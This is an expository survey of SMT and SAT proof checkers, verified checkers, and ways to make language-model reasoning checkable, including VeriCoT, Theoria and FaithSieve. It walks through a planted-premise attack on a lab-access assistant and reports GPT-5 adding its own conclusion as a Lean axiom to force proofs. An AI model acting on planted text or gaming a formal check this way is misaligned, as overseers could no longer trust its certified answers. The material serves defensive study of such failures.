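### Who checks SMT proofs

Some checkers are ordinary programs, and others rely on a proof assistant.

| Checker | Reads | Main things to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Carcara | Alethe | Its own code, written in Rust |
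| Ethos | CPC | Its own code, written in C++, and the file that defines CPC's rules |
| SMTCoq | Part of Alethe, from older versions of veriT | The kernel of the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) and the conversion of verified code into a program |
| Isabelle | Alethe | Isabelle's kernel |
| Lean-SMT | Part of CPC | Lean's kernel |

Nobody has formally verified Carcara. *PICID* (2025), which uses Alethe proofs to check claims about neural networks, still describes it as more trustworthy than most neural network verifiers, including its own. It cites Carcara's maturity, much smaller codebase and exact arithmetic.

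Isabelle and Lean-SMT reconstruct a solver's proof by using each step as instructions for building their own proof, which the kernel then checks. They don't accept a step just because its rule's name is on a list. SMTCoq instead runs a checker that its developers have proved correct. This is fast, but any change to the proof format means redoing part of the correctness proof. Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) chose reconstruction for Lean-SMT partly because cvc5's proof format was still changing.

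A checker also has to check that the proof starts from the right assumptions. If a proof uses an assumption that isn't in the original problem, the verdict can be false even when every step is correct. When Lachnitt and colleagues turned Isabelle into a standalone checker, matching the proof's assumptions to the problem was one of the main complications, because solvers may rename or rearrange the assumptions.

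A proof that is valid in the standard language for SMT problems could be invalid in Lean, because the SMT language assumes that every type has at least one member, while Lean allows empty types. Lean-SMT handles this by failing whenever a step needs a member that Lean can't show to exist.

### Gaps in SMT proofs

SAT proofs in these formats have no unexplained steps, but SMT proofs sometimes do. Alethe has a rule called "hole" for steps that fit no other rule. It also has a rule for integer inequalities that gives a conclusion without hints, so a checker may have to solve a hard problem to confirm it. Lachnitt and colleagues count both as holes. Carcara can fill most holes of the second kind in veriT's proofs by using cvc5 to produce a detailed derivation.

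cvc5's own format has a similar device. When the solver uses a rule that the formal definition of CPC doesn't yet include, it prints a "trust" step, which can assert any formula without justification. Ethos reports "incomplete" for a proof that contains one and "correct" otherwise. Treating "incomplete" as a weaker kind of acceptance would be a serious mistake where an adversary might be involved, because a single trust step could assert the contradiction that the whole proof is supposed to reach. To keep the guarantee, a system has to count these proofs as rejected, even though most of them are probably harmless.

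Support also depends on the kind of data. Alethe had rules for linear arithmetic and for functions about which nothing is known, but in 2025 it still had none for bit-vectors, which represent the fixed-width numbers inside computers. Lean-SMT lacked support for bit-vectors, floating-point numbers and text strings. cvc5 can produce proofs about bit-vectors, but proof assistants can't check them through Alethe or Lean-SMT. The same problem may affect questions about storage policies, since policies often compare names and paths as text.

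Mohamed and colleagues tested Lean-SMT on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems of kinds it supports, taken from the 2024 SMT competition, with a 20-minute limit for solving and checking combined. cvc5 produced 21,595 proofs, and Lean-SMT verified 15,271 of them, which is 71% of the proofs and about 62% of all the problems. Ethos verified 98% of the proofs it received. Some of cvc5's proofs contained holes, and both checkers examined only the other steps, so the share of fully checked proofs may be somewhat lower. Lean-SMT supported only about 200 of CPC's more than 662 rules, chosen because they cover the most common goals in Lean.

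Lachnitt and colleagues got much better results with problems that came from Isabelle. In their largest set, cvc5 solved 2,924 of 5,000 problems, and Isabelle reconstructed 2,906 of the proofs, over 99%. These problems are structured differently from typical competition problems, which often contain enormous nested formulas, and Isabelle's rules had developed around proofs of problems like its own. The failures often came from holes or from the arithmetic rule with multipliers, which can be slow to check. Coverage depends heavily on where the problems come from, as the difference between 71% and 99% shows.

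The SMT competition (SMT-COMP), unlike the SAT Competition, doesn't require proofs of unsatisfiability. In 2023, it ran an exhibition proof track in which developers could bring their own checkers. The 2026 rules (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, 2026) list five tracks, of which one validates satisfying assignments and none is for proofs of unsatisfiability. One obstacle is that SMT developers haven't agreed on a standard proof format.

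### Checkers with a proof of their own

Even a small checker can contain mistakes, so several groups have used a proof assistant to prove their LRAT checkers sound. Hints helped make these checkers practical. A later verified checker took under three seconds to check a proof that had taken an early one about a week.

Such a theorem guarantees only the steps it covers. In *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and colleagues note that the theorem for their first versions covered the formula in the computer's memory but not the file it came from. They give the example of an "evil" parser, which reads the file but always returns a formula containing only the empty clause. The checker would correctly accept a proof that this trivial formula is unsatisfiable, and the user would take this as a result about the formula in the file.

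Proving the parser correct seemed too difficult, so the checker returns the formula it actually refuted. A very simple program prints this formula to a new file, and a standard comparison tool compares it with the original. A malicious parser would also have to get past that comparison.

The correctness proofs of later checkers also cover the parser. In *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, Tan, Heule and Myreen describe a theorem about the checker's machine code, so a compiler bug can't undermine it. If the program prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", then the file named in the command exists, and its contents parse to an unsatisfiable formula. The theorem assumes that the processor and operating system behave as modeled. It also allows the program to run out of memory, in which case the user gets no verdict. Tan and colleagues also proved that printing any formula and parsing the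 result gives the same formula. This is a useful test of the parser, but it doesn't show how the parser treats files that the printer would never produce.

Lammich closed this remaining gap with a formal grammar of DIMACS, the standard text format for SAT problems. The grammar defines which strings represent which formulas, and Lammich proved that no string represents more than one formula. By the main theorem, if the checker accepts, the input bytes correctly represent an unsatisfiable formula. The theorem also guarantees that the checker terminates and leaves the input unchanged.

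The theorem holds for any certificate, including a malicious one, because Lammich's model of the function that reads the certificate specifies how many bytes may arrive but not what they contain.

In another respect, the guarantee is narrower than cake_lpr's. Lammich's proof covers an intermediate form of the code, called LLVM, and users have to trust both the compiler that turns it into machine code and a short C program that opens the files and prints the result. Both checkers also depend on the proof assistants used to verify them, which have had bugs too. Still, the work was manageable for one person. Lammich spent about 40 hours on prototypes and another 200 on the verified version.

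A sound checker may still fail to accept valid certificates. In Lammich's experiments on 151 problems from the 2022 SAT Competition, the new checker accepted all the certificates, but cake_lpr failed on 13. It ran out of memory on six, ran out of time on one, and couldn't read the input on the other six, probably because it interprets the file format strictly.

Verification has recently extended to solvers that spread a problem over many machines and share learned clauses. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a research group's announcement, presents the first formally verified program that checks these solvers' steps while they run, along with a soundness theorem.

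## Getting checkable derivations from a language model

A solver records its certificate as it searches, but a language model works in ordinary text, which no small program can check. Researchers have tried four approaches to this problem, which differ in what writes the derivation and what checks it.

| Design | Who writes the derivation | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a formula | A solver | A certificate checker, or nobody if the user trusts the solver |
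| The model writes the certificate | The model | A fixed program |
| A solver checks the model's steps | The model, in ordinary language | A solver, after a model has translated each step |
| Models check the steps | A model, in structured text | Other models |

Toward the bottom of the table, models do more of the checking, which lets a system handle more ordinary questions but weakens the guarantee.

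### The model writes a formula

In the storage example, the model translated the question and a solver did all the reasoning. Two early systems with this design, Logic-LM and SatLM, date from 2023. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes Logic-LM as a pipeline that translates a problem into logic, runs a solver and repairs the formulas over several rounds. SatLM prompts a model to write a list of constraints for the solver.

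An example from Feng and colleagues shows what a translation has to contain. A document states that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

The model writes the facts and the rule as formulas, adds the statement that Charlie does *not* qualify, and passes everything to the solver. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", Charlie must qualify. On a first attempt, though, the solver can find a solution in which Charlie is 40 years old, because no formula connects a birth year with an age. The model also has to state that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, which most people would leave out of an explanation. With that premise, the formulas have no solution, and the solver can output a certificate.

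If the verdict is still "satisfiable", the system should repeat the test with the opposite statement, that Charlie does qualify. If both versions are satisfiable, the facts don't determine whether Charlie qualifies.

Planted text has fewer ways to affect the result here than in the other designs, because the model's own reasoning never counts as evidence. Planted text can still change the formulas, and the solver would then correctly solve the wrong problem.

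### The model writes the certificate

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to output an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that the answer is correct. They call such a model self-proving.

Their definition separates what the checker guarantees from what the model achieves. Let F*(x) be the correct answer to a question x. A prover is anything that tries to convince the checker V, which may ask it questions over several rounds. V has soundness error s if, for every question x, every wrong answer y ≠ F*(x) and every prover P,

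Pr[V accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s.

P may have unlimited computing power and know exactly how V works. The SAT and arithmetic checkers in the previous section ask no questions and have s = 0. Checkers that ask random questions usually have a small positive s, and they can settle some harder questions. A model with parameters θ then has verifiability

ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts the model's answer to x],

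for a question x drawn at random from some distribution. Soundness belongs to the checker and holds for every question. Verifiability belongs to the model and is only an average: it is the coverage to expect on questions of that kind. A model with verifiability β also gives correct answers at least β − s of the time. Somebody who poisons the model's training data can reduce its verifiability, perhaps to zero, but can't change s.

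Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, an ordinary program produces certificates that the checker accepts, and the model learns to predict them token by token. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own certificates, and training reinforces only the ones that pass. The update follows the gradient

∇ver(θ) = E[A · Σ ∇log p(t)],

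where A is 1 if the checker accepts and 0 if it rejects, and the sum runs over the tokens t that the model wrote, each with probability p(t). RLVF needs no example certificates. But if the model never writes a valid one, A is always 0 and the model learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues start from a model that has already learned from examples.

They tested both methods on greatest common divisors. As in the example of 212 and 159, the certificate is a pair of whole numbers that combine the two inputs into the divisor. They trained a tiny model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

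| Training | Correct answers (%) | Answers with a valid certificate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
| Example certificates | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| Example certificates, then RLVF | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Example certificates with working | 98.6 | 96.0 |

After learning from plain examples, the model gave a correct answer without a valid certificate for well over a third of the pairs. Finding the divisor was evidently much easier than proving it correct. A user who accepts only certified answers would have to discard all of these.

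The biggest improvement came from adding the first steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples. The model writes these steps before its certificate, and a simple program removes them before the checker runs. Amit and colleagues also tested whether the model was just carrying out the algorithm. If so, a model trained on the first T steps could prove only the pairs that need at most T steps, but every model did better. RLVF helped too, but it took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with the added steps.

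When a certificate is too hard to find from the question, a developer can choose the certificate first and build a question around it. For instance, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is hard, but it is much easier to pick the factors, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. A model trained on these questions may learn patterns specific to the program that built them and do worse on questions from other sources.

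An ordinary program can compute and certify greatest common divisors almost instantly, so the experiment shows only that a neural network can learn to write certificates. The method also needs a separate model for each task. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. In its section on later work, Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large models, as an implementation of RLVF.

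That later work doesn't necessarily keep the guarantee. Training of this kind often compares the model's answer with an answer key, but a user's new question has no key. The model may become more accurate without becoming self-proving. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that self-proving models differ from most related work in that a fixed checker tests every answer when the model is in use.

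Learning to write certificates lowered the small model's accuracy by about one percentage point. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays unchanged, while the other restates the solution in checkable form and must keep the same answer. The proposal's verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so it doesn't offer the guarantee of a sound checker.

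Amit and colleagues also count models that write formal proofs, for example in Lean, as self-proving models for a particular proof system. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 general-purpose models on writing formal proofs in a language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. In basic propositional logic, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On another set of proofs, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. All five models date from 2025, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe progress as strikingly fast, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

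Their more lasting finding is that models often had a good plan for a proof but carried it out badly, which they showed by building a checker that overlooks small slips in notation. Models also wrote faulty steps that they rejected when given the same inference on its own.

### A solver checks each step

VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, lets a model reason in ordinary language and then tests the reasoning with the SMT solver Z3. It keeps a list of accepted statements, which starts out empty, and goes through the chain of thought one step at a time:

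1. A model translates the step into a formula. If it still fails after several attempts, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. Z3 tests whether the accepted statements contradict the formula. If they do, VeriCoT marks the step "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted statements imply the formula. If they do, the formula joins the list.
4. Otherwise, a model looks for premises in the question, the source document or common sense and translates them into logic. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the list, and Z3 repeats the test with the rest. If the formula now follows, it joins the list along with its premises. If not, VeriCoT marks the step "ungrounded".

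Z3 runs both tests as satisfiability checks. Let F be the conjunction of the accepted statements and S the new formula. The statements contradict S if "F and S" has no solution, and they imply S if "F and not S" has no solution. Discarding contradictory premises is essential because contradictory statements imply everything, so accepting even one such premise would let every later step pass.

In the benefits example, the model's reasoning has four steps:

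- **Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.** The list is empty, so it can't imply anything about Charlie. A model finds the same facts in the question and adds them as a premise.
- **Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.** This doesn't follow from a birth year alone. A model supplies the commonsense premise about ages, and the step then follows because 2023 − 2005 = 18.
- **Anyone who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.** A model finds the rule in the document. The rule covers everyone under 21, so it implies this narrower version.
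- **Charlie qualifies.** This follows from the list without any new premise.

If the document didn't contain the rule, VeriCoT would mark the third step as ungrounded. If the last step claimed that Charlie doesn't qualify, it would be a contradiction. Feng and colleagues give "Charlie is at most 15" as another contradiction, but that step is ungrounded unless a model also supplies a lower limit on Charlie's age. The premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 14 is consistent with both statements.

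A chain of thought passes only if every step passes. The user then gets a list of the premises as well, which is usually easier to review than the original reasoning because it includes those the model didn't state.

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small artificial collections of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. In a second experiment, they gave the model an explanation of why its reasoning had failed and let it revise that reasoning.

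| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before any check (%) | 75.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning that passed (%) | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| Correct answers among those (%) | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Reasoning that passed, with revision (%) | 60.1 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| Correct answers among those (%) | 90.1 | 86.3 | 85.5 |

The check was most useful on ProofWriter, where the questions are close to formal logic. On BioASQ, it rejected three quarters of the answers and raised precision by only about three percentage points. Coverage was lowest on tax law, where a wrong answer can be expensive.

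Most of the rejected reasoning was ungrounded. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Ordinary explanations leave so many premises unstated that a solver can confirm hardly any of these explanations as written.

Precision stays below 100% even if Z3 never makes a mistake, because models write the formulas and choose the premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that either is correct. The tests also included only errors the model made by itself, not deliberate attempts to get bad reasoning past the check. An attacker could probably get bad reasoning through more often than accidental errors do, since VeriCoT accepts premises from the source document and the attacker may have written part of it.

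Unlike a sound checker, VeriCoT can become less reliable when a model gets more attempts. On ProofWriter, revision raised the share of all answers that passed by 14.9 percentage points, and the share that both passed and were correct by 11.6 points. So only about 78% of the newly accepted answers were correct, hardly more than the 75.8% of all answers that were correct before any check. The figure was higher on the other two sets, at about 93% on BioASQ and 84% on SARA, so revision doesn't always weaken the filter. But developers who let a model retry until it passes should separately measure how often the answers accepted after a retry are correct.

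Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to select training data for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on reasoning that had passed the check raised its accuracy on ProofWriter from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training on randomly selected reasoning resulted in 47.3%.

Most of the team works at Amazon Web Services. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with logical rules derived from a customer's documents.

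### Models check the steps

Many expert arguments are hard to translate into logic. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, keep the argument in ordinary language but rewrite it in a format that exposes gaps, and they use language models for all the checking.

One model proposes an answer, using web search if needed. Another model rewrites the solution as a series of states. A state lists what is known so far and what is still to be found, beginning with the unknown answer. Each step leads to a new state and is justified by one citation, computation or fact stated in the problem.

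The central rule is that the justification must account for every change between one state and the next. If Δ is the set of changes and L is the set of changes that the stated evidence permits, the rule is

Δ ⊆ L.

Under Theoria's rule, the justification for a step must permit the change, even if the new state is true. Suppose an argument goes from x² = x to x = 1 by computation, dividing both sides by x. This works only if x isn't 0, a condition that a reader of ordinary prose can easily miss. The rule requires "x ≠ 0" to appear in an earlier state, with its own justification. If it's missing, a judge should reject the step.

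Each judge is a language model instructed to look for errors in one type of justification. A separate judge compares the first state with the problem, because no step would justify an assumption slipped in there. A filter can overrule objections it classifies as pedantic, and the system can add a standard convention as an explicit assumption. Rejected arguments go back for a limited number of repairs. Theoria then either certifies an answer or gives none.

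Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 problems from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. It certified answers to 105 of them (56.8% coverage), and 96 of those answers matched the answer key (91.4% precision, with a 95% confidence interval from 84.5% to 95.4%). The model that proposed the answers was right on 83.8% of all 185 problems. Some of the nine mismatches may be mistakes in the key. A review by a panel of four models supported Theoria's answer on two of them and the key's on one, and was inconclusive on the other six.

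On 65 graduate-level science questions from another benchmark, GPQA Diamond, Theoria certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right. It certified all 7 general physics answers but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where multi-step synthesis is hard to express in this format.

A much simpler method did just as well on the expert problems. Saldivar and Slivinski asked two models to read each whole solution and rate their confidence in the answer. Among each model's 105 highest-rated answers, 97 and 98 were correct, compared with Theoria's 96. Theoria's elaborate format therefore didn't improve precision on natural errors, though it did lead to different mistakes. At least one of the three methods accepted a wrong answer on 15 problems, but all three did so on only two. Of the 67 answers that all three methods accepted, 65 were right, but accepting only those answers reduced coverage to 36%.

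### The planted-error test

The format made a clearer difference when the errors were deliberate. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 proofs, each with one planted error, in 15 fields from algebra to economics. GPT-5.5 checked them once with Theoria's separate steps and once by reading the whole proof.

| Planted error | Number of proofs | Caught step by step | Caught by reading the whole proof |
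|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The same model did the checking in both cases, so the difference comes from the format. Nearly all of it is in hidden premises, and Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern. They divide missed errors into two groups:

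P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed).

In ordinary prose, a judge has to notice that a hidden premise is missing. Theoria's format turns the hidden premise into a change without a justification, which reduces the first term. The format doesn't help with a wrong number, which is as visible in a paragraph as in a list of states, so catching it depends on whether the judge recalculates correctly. The same goes for a real theorem used where its conditions don't hold.

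Arithmetic steps don't need a fallible judge. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest handing them to a solver or a computer algebra system, but Theoria doesn't do this yet.

A high detection rate means little if the judge also rejects sound proofs. In a smaller test with 24 flawed proofs written by hand, Theoria's judges caught all 24 and the whole-proof judge caught 22. Neither system ended up rejecting any of the test's six sound proofs, but six are too few to rule out a substantial rate of false alarms. The larger test included 15 sound proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski don't report how the judges rated them.

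### What a fallible judge gives up

An adversary who keeps trying will probably get a false claim past a fallible judge eventually. Theoria's judges missed 5 of the 95 planted errors. If every flawed proof had the same independent chance of slipping through, an adversary who submitted 13 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted. The real chance could be higher, because Saldivar and Slivinski didn't test a prover that had learned to fool these judges, and the repair loop allows a bad argument more than one attempt. Judges also read the argument as text, so instructions planted in it could influence them.

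A judge's verdict can also change from one run to the next. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) examines how often each of two open models gives the same verdict on a mathematical proof across repeated runs. The rate fell steadily as the number of runs rose from one to seven. Any judge whose verdicts vary will show some decline, because each added run is another chance to disagree, whereas a deterministic checker would stay at 100%.

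Taking a vote among repeated runs of a model may do little to improve its accuracy. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-9B look for the first error, if any, in each of 200 pieces of reasoning, half of them correct. A single run gave the right answer 51.6% of the time, and a vote among 241 runs did so 51.0% of the time. All 241 runs agreed on 90 of the 200 problems. Voting cancels random mistakes, but many of this model's mistakes were systematic, and an adversary can exploit a systematic mistake repeatedly.

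### Adding Lean to a judge

Wang and colleagues built FaithSieve to find the first error in a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. It uses a sound checker for the parts of the argument that Lean can handle and model judges for the rest. A model splits the proof into small transitions, selects the suspicious ones and writes down what each would have to establish. Purely numerical claims go to an ordinary program. For other claims, a model writes a statement in Lean.

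The Lean statement may differ from what the proof actually claims, so a model first scores how faithful it is:

S = √(P × C) × H.

P measures whether the statement keeps the right premises, C whether it keeps the conclusion, and H whether the overall meaning is the same. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the three are multiplied, so a good score on one can't make up for a very bad score on another. Statements that score too low go back for revision. If a statement passes, a proof-searching model tries to prove either the claim or its negation, and Lean checks the result. If the model finds neither proof within ten minutes, FaithSieve treats the result as inconclusive and doesn't count it against the original argument.

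Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad-style proofs. FaithSieve identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% with FaithSieve and 75.0% without it.

When Wang and colleagues loosened the faithfulness test, sound proofs of the wrong statements lowered the olympiad score to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 without any formal checking. The test itself is also fallible. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and considered 20 unfaithful, 13 of which the test had accepted.

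Splitting the proof into small transitions mattered even more, and without it the score dropped to 60.9%. When a step is long, a strong prover may confirm its conclusion by finding a different proof, even though the original argument for that step is wrong.

FaithSieve didn't reduce the number of flawed proofs accepted, which is the most important figure for a defense. It accepted 8 of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs, as many as GPT-5.4 alone, and 6 of the 70 flawed university proofs, compared with 4 for GPT-5.4. The gains came from locating errors more precisely and rejecting fewer correct proofs, for example 14 instead of 33 of the 153 correct olympiad proofs. Lean therefore increased coverage and left precision almost unchanged. The system used about 137 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 alone. All the flawed proofs came from GPT-4o's ordinary attempts, so these counts don't measure how many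 flawed proofs a deliberate attacker could get accepted.

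## Whether the formal statement and its premises are the right ones

A checker compares a certificate with a formal statement, not with the original question, so a valid proof of the wrong statement passes even the strictest check. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the blog Xena, gives a two-line example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, if a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ.

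Buzzard's Lean version looks right but is false. It makes this claim for all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because a false statement can be well formed.

Nobody can prove this version, so anyone who tried would probably notice the zeros. But its negation has a very short proof. A system that used a prover to try to prove either the statement or its negation would get a valid certificate that "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false, even though every part of the trusted base worked correctly.

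Buzzard's example is a mistranslated question. A formal claim can also mislead readers if one of its definitions has an unexpected meaning or its proof starts from a false premise.

### Definitions with unexpected meanings

Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes. This was still unproved when Karazoupis (2026) wrote and proved a deliberately misleading Lean version of it in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The Lean version requires p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass for n = 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0.

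All six kernel checks in the experiment accepted the proof. Karazoupis then used ordinary arithmetic to test whether 3 and 3 add up to each of 999,998 even numbers, and they did only for 6. Extra checkers don't help against this kind of error, since they all check the same wrong statement.

The same thing happens by accident. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In January 2026, readers of a Lean forum examined a published formal statement of the problem in a thread started by Freeman (2026), *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*. The statement offered two alternatives, roughly that solutions stay smooth or that they break down. Its definition of a solution included the region the fluid occupies and gave that region a default value, which the author apparently thought was fixed. But a user could choose an empty region, where every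 condition on the fluid holds automatically. Within four hours, one reader had used this and another mistake to prove that both alternatives were false as written.

A hidden condition can also leave a theorem almost empty. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean project with a theorem about random changes that average zero, given everything known so far. An early version had an off-by-one mistake in a definition, so each change counted as already known. A known quantity that averages zero must be zero, so the theorem, though its proof was valid, covered only changes that are always zero.

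### A false premise in a valid argument

Suppose a company's assistant decides whether contractors may enter a laboratory. By the company's rule, contractors may enter if they have a current contract and have passed the safety course. Dana has a contract but never took the course. Somebody adds a sentence to a project document saying that Dana passed it in March. The assistant reads the rule, the staff register and the document, and writes four clauses about Dana:

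1. not contract, or not course, or enter (the rule)
2. contract (the staff register)
3. course (the project document)
4. not enter (the opposite of the proposed answer)

Clauses 2 and 3 make "contract" and "course" true. Clause 1 then requires "enter" to be true, and clause 4 requires it to be false. The checker accepts the verdict "unsatisfiable", and the assistant reports that Dana may enter.

Every step is correct, and so is the translation, because the document really does say that Dana passed. The certificate establishes this claim:

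(rule and contract and course) implies enter.

That claim is true. The certificate provides no evidence that Dana took the course, and a checker has no way to find out.

Without clause 3, the other clauses are satisfied when "contract" is true and the other two variables are false, so no certificate exists. The attack therefore depends on a single sentence. A solver can test a set of premises for contradictions, so the sentence would be easier to catch if it contradicted something else the assistant had read, but a false statement that is consistent with everything else passes that test.

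### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

A model can also introduce a false premise by itself. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models wrote each problem's premises in Lean as axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A model could therefore make a proof succeed by adding an axiom that the problem didn't state.

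In the first of four conditions, a model translated the problem, wrote a proof and chose the answer freely. In the second, it had to prove a specified answer or report failure, and it attempted each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false". The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. In the fourth, the model first wrote the axioms and the statement, then, in a separate stage, tried to prove the statement without changing either.

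Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when the model did both jobs at once. Models told to prove the wrong answer usually reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5, as judge, reviewed 124 wrong proofs from the first three conditions and considered the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint seems to have had some effect, since the judge found unfaithful translations in 17 of 49 wrong proofs with it and 12 of 75 without it.

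Splitting the work made the results worse. The table shows how often the models were right when they gave a definite answer.

| Correct definite answers (%) | GPT-5, one stage | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one stage | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 93.8 | 70.5 | 93.9 | 78.2 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 98.2 | 90.9 | 96.7 | 82.8 |

GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a failed proof attempt. In more than half of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms at this stage, and its mistakes came earlier, in the translation.

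In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the task is to decide whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof also needs the premise that those Olympics were held in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the given premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about Tokyo as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. The answer key says "true", so a test that scores only answers would give DeepSeek-R1 credit for an answer that depends on an unfaithful translation.

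A simple program could block the axioms GPT-5 added by comparing the two stages and rejecting any proof with a new axiom. The experiment relied only on an instruction to leave the axioms alone. No comparable check works against a bad translation, and the judge missed the one about Tokyo.

The result is mildly reassuring about how models behave when nobody interferes with them, but it doesn't cover planted text or poisoned training. Both models also date from 2025, and the judge made mistakes, so it probably missed some unfaithful translations.

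### How much the wording matters

An attacker who can influence how a question is worded might change its formal version without saying anything false. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate mathematical statements into Lean code from the original wording and two rewordings. Claude's first attempts compiled 37% of the time with the original wording, and 45% and 47% of the time with the rewordings. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from about 10% to 7%.

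Wording clearly affects the output, but these figures are weak evidence about meaning. Code that compiles can have the wrong meaning, and Moore and Shah's other measure, overlap with a reference translation, compares text rather than meaning. The models had also produced the rewordings from the formal statements, so the new wording may have been closer to Lean than the original was, which could explain why Claude did better with it. The experiment doesn't measure how often an innocent-looking rewording produces a valid statement with a different meaning, which is the rate that matters for an attack.

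### Auditing AI-written Lean code

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the proof covers the main theorem.

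A smaller omission is harder to notice. Qiu and colleagues point to another OpenAI paper, whose result requires a two-dimensional object. The Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks was much less successful. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, quote Lean users who examined the resulting library of about 45,000 declarations. One looked at a book for which Meta had reported a 56% success rate and couldn't find a single target statement without a fatal error. Meta had used mainly other AI systems to check that its translations were faithful.

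Auditors can't simply flag every difference between a text and its formal version. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) presents a collection of 4,076 such differences, each linking a line of Lean to a sentence in the source. Sentence-by-sentence translation is often impossible, and models can use millions of tokens attempting it before they stop. A good translation may therefore look quite unlike the original.

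### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

The halting problem is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is even harder.

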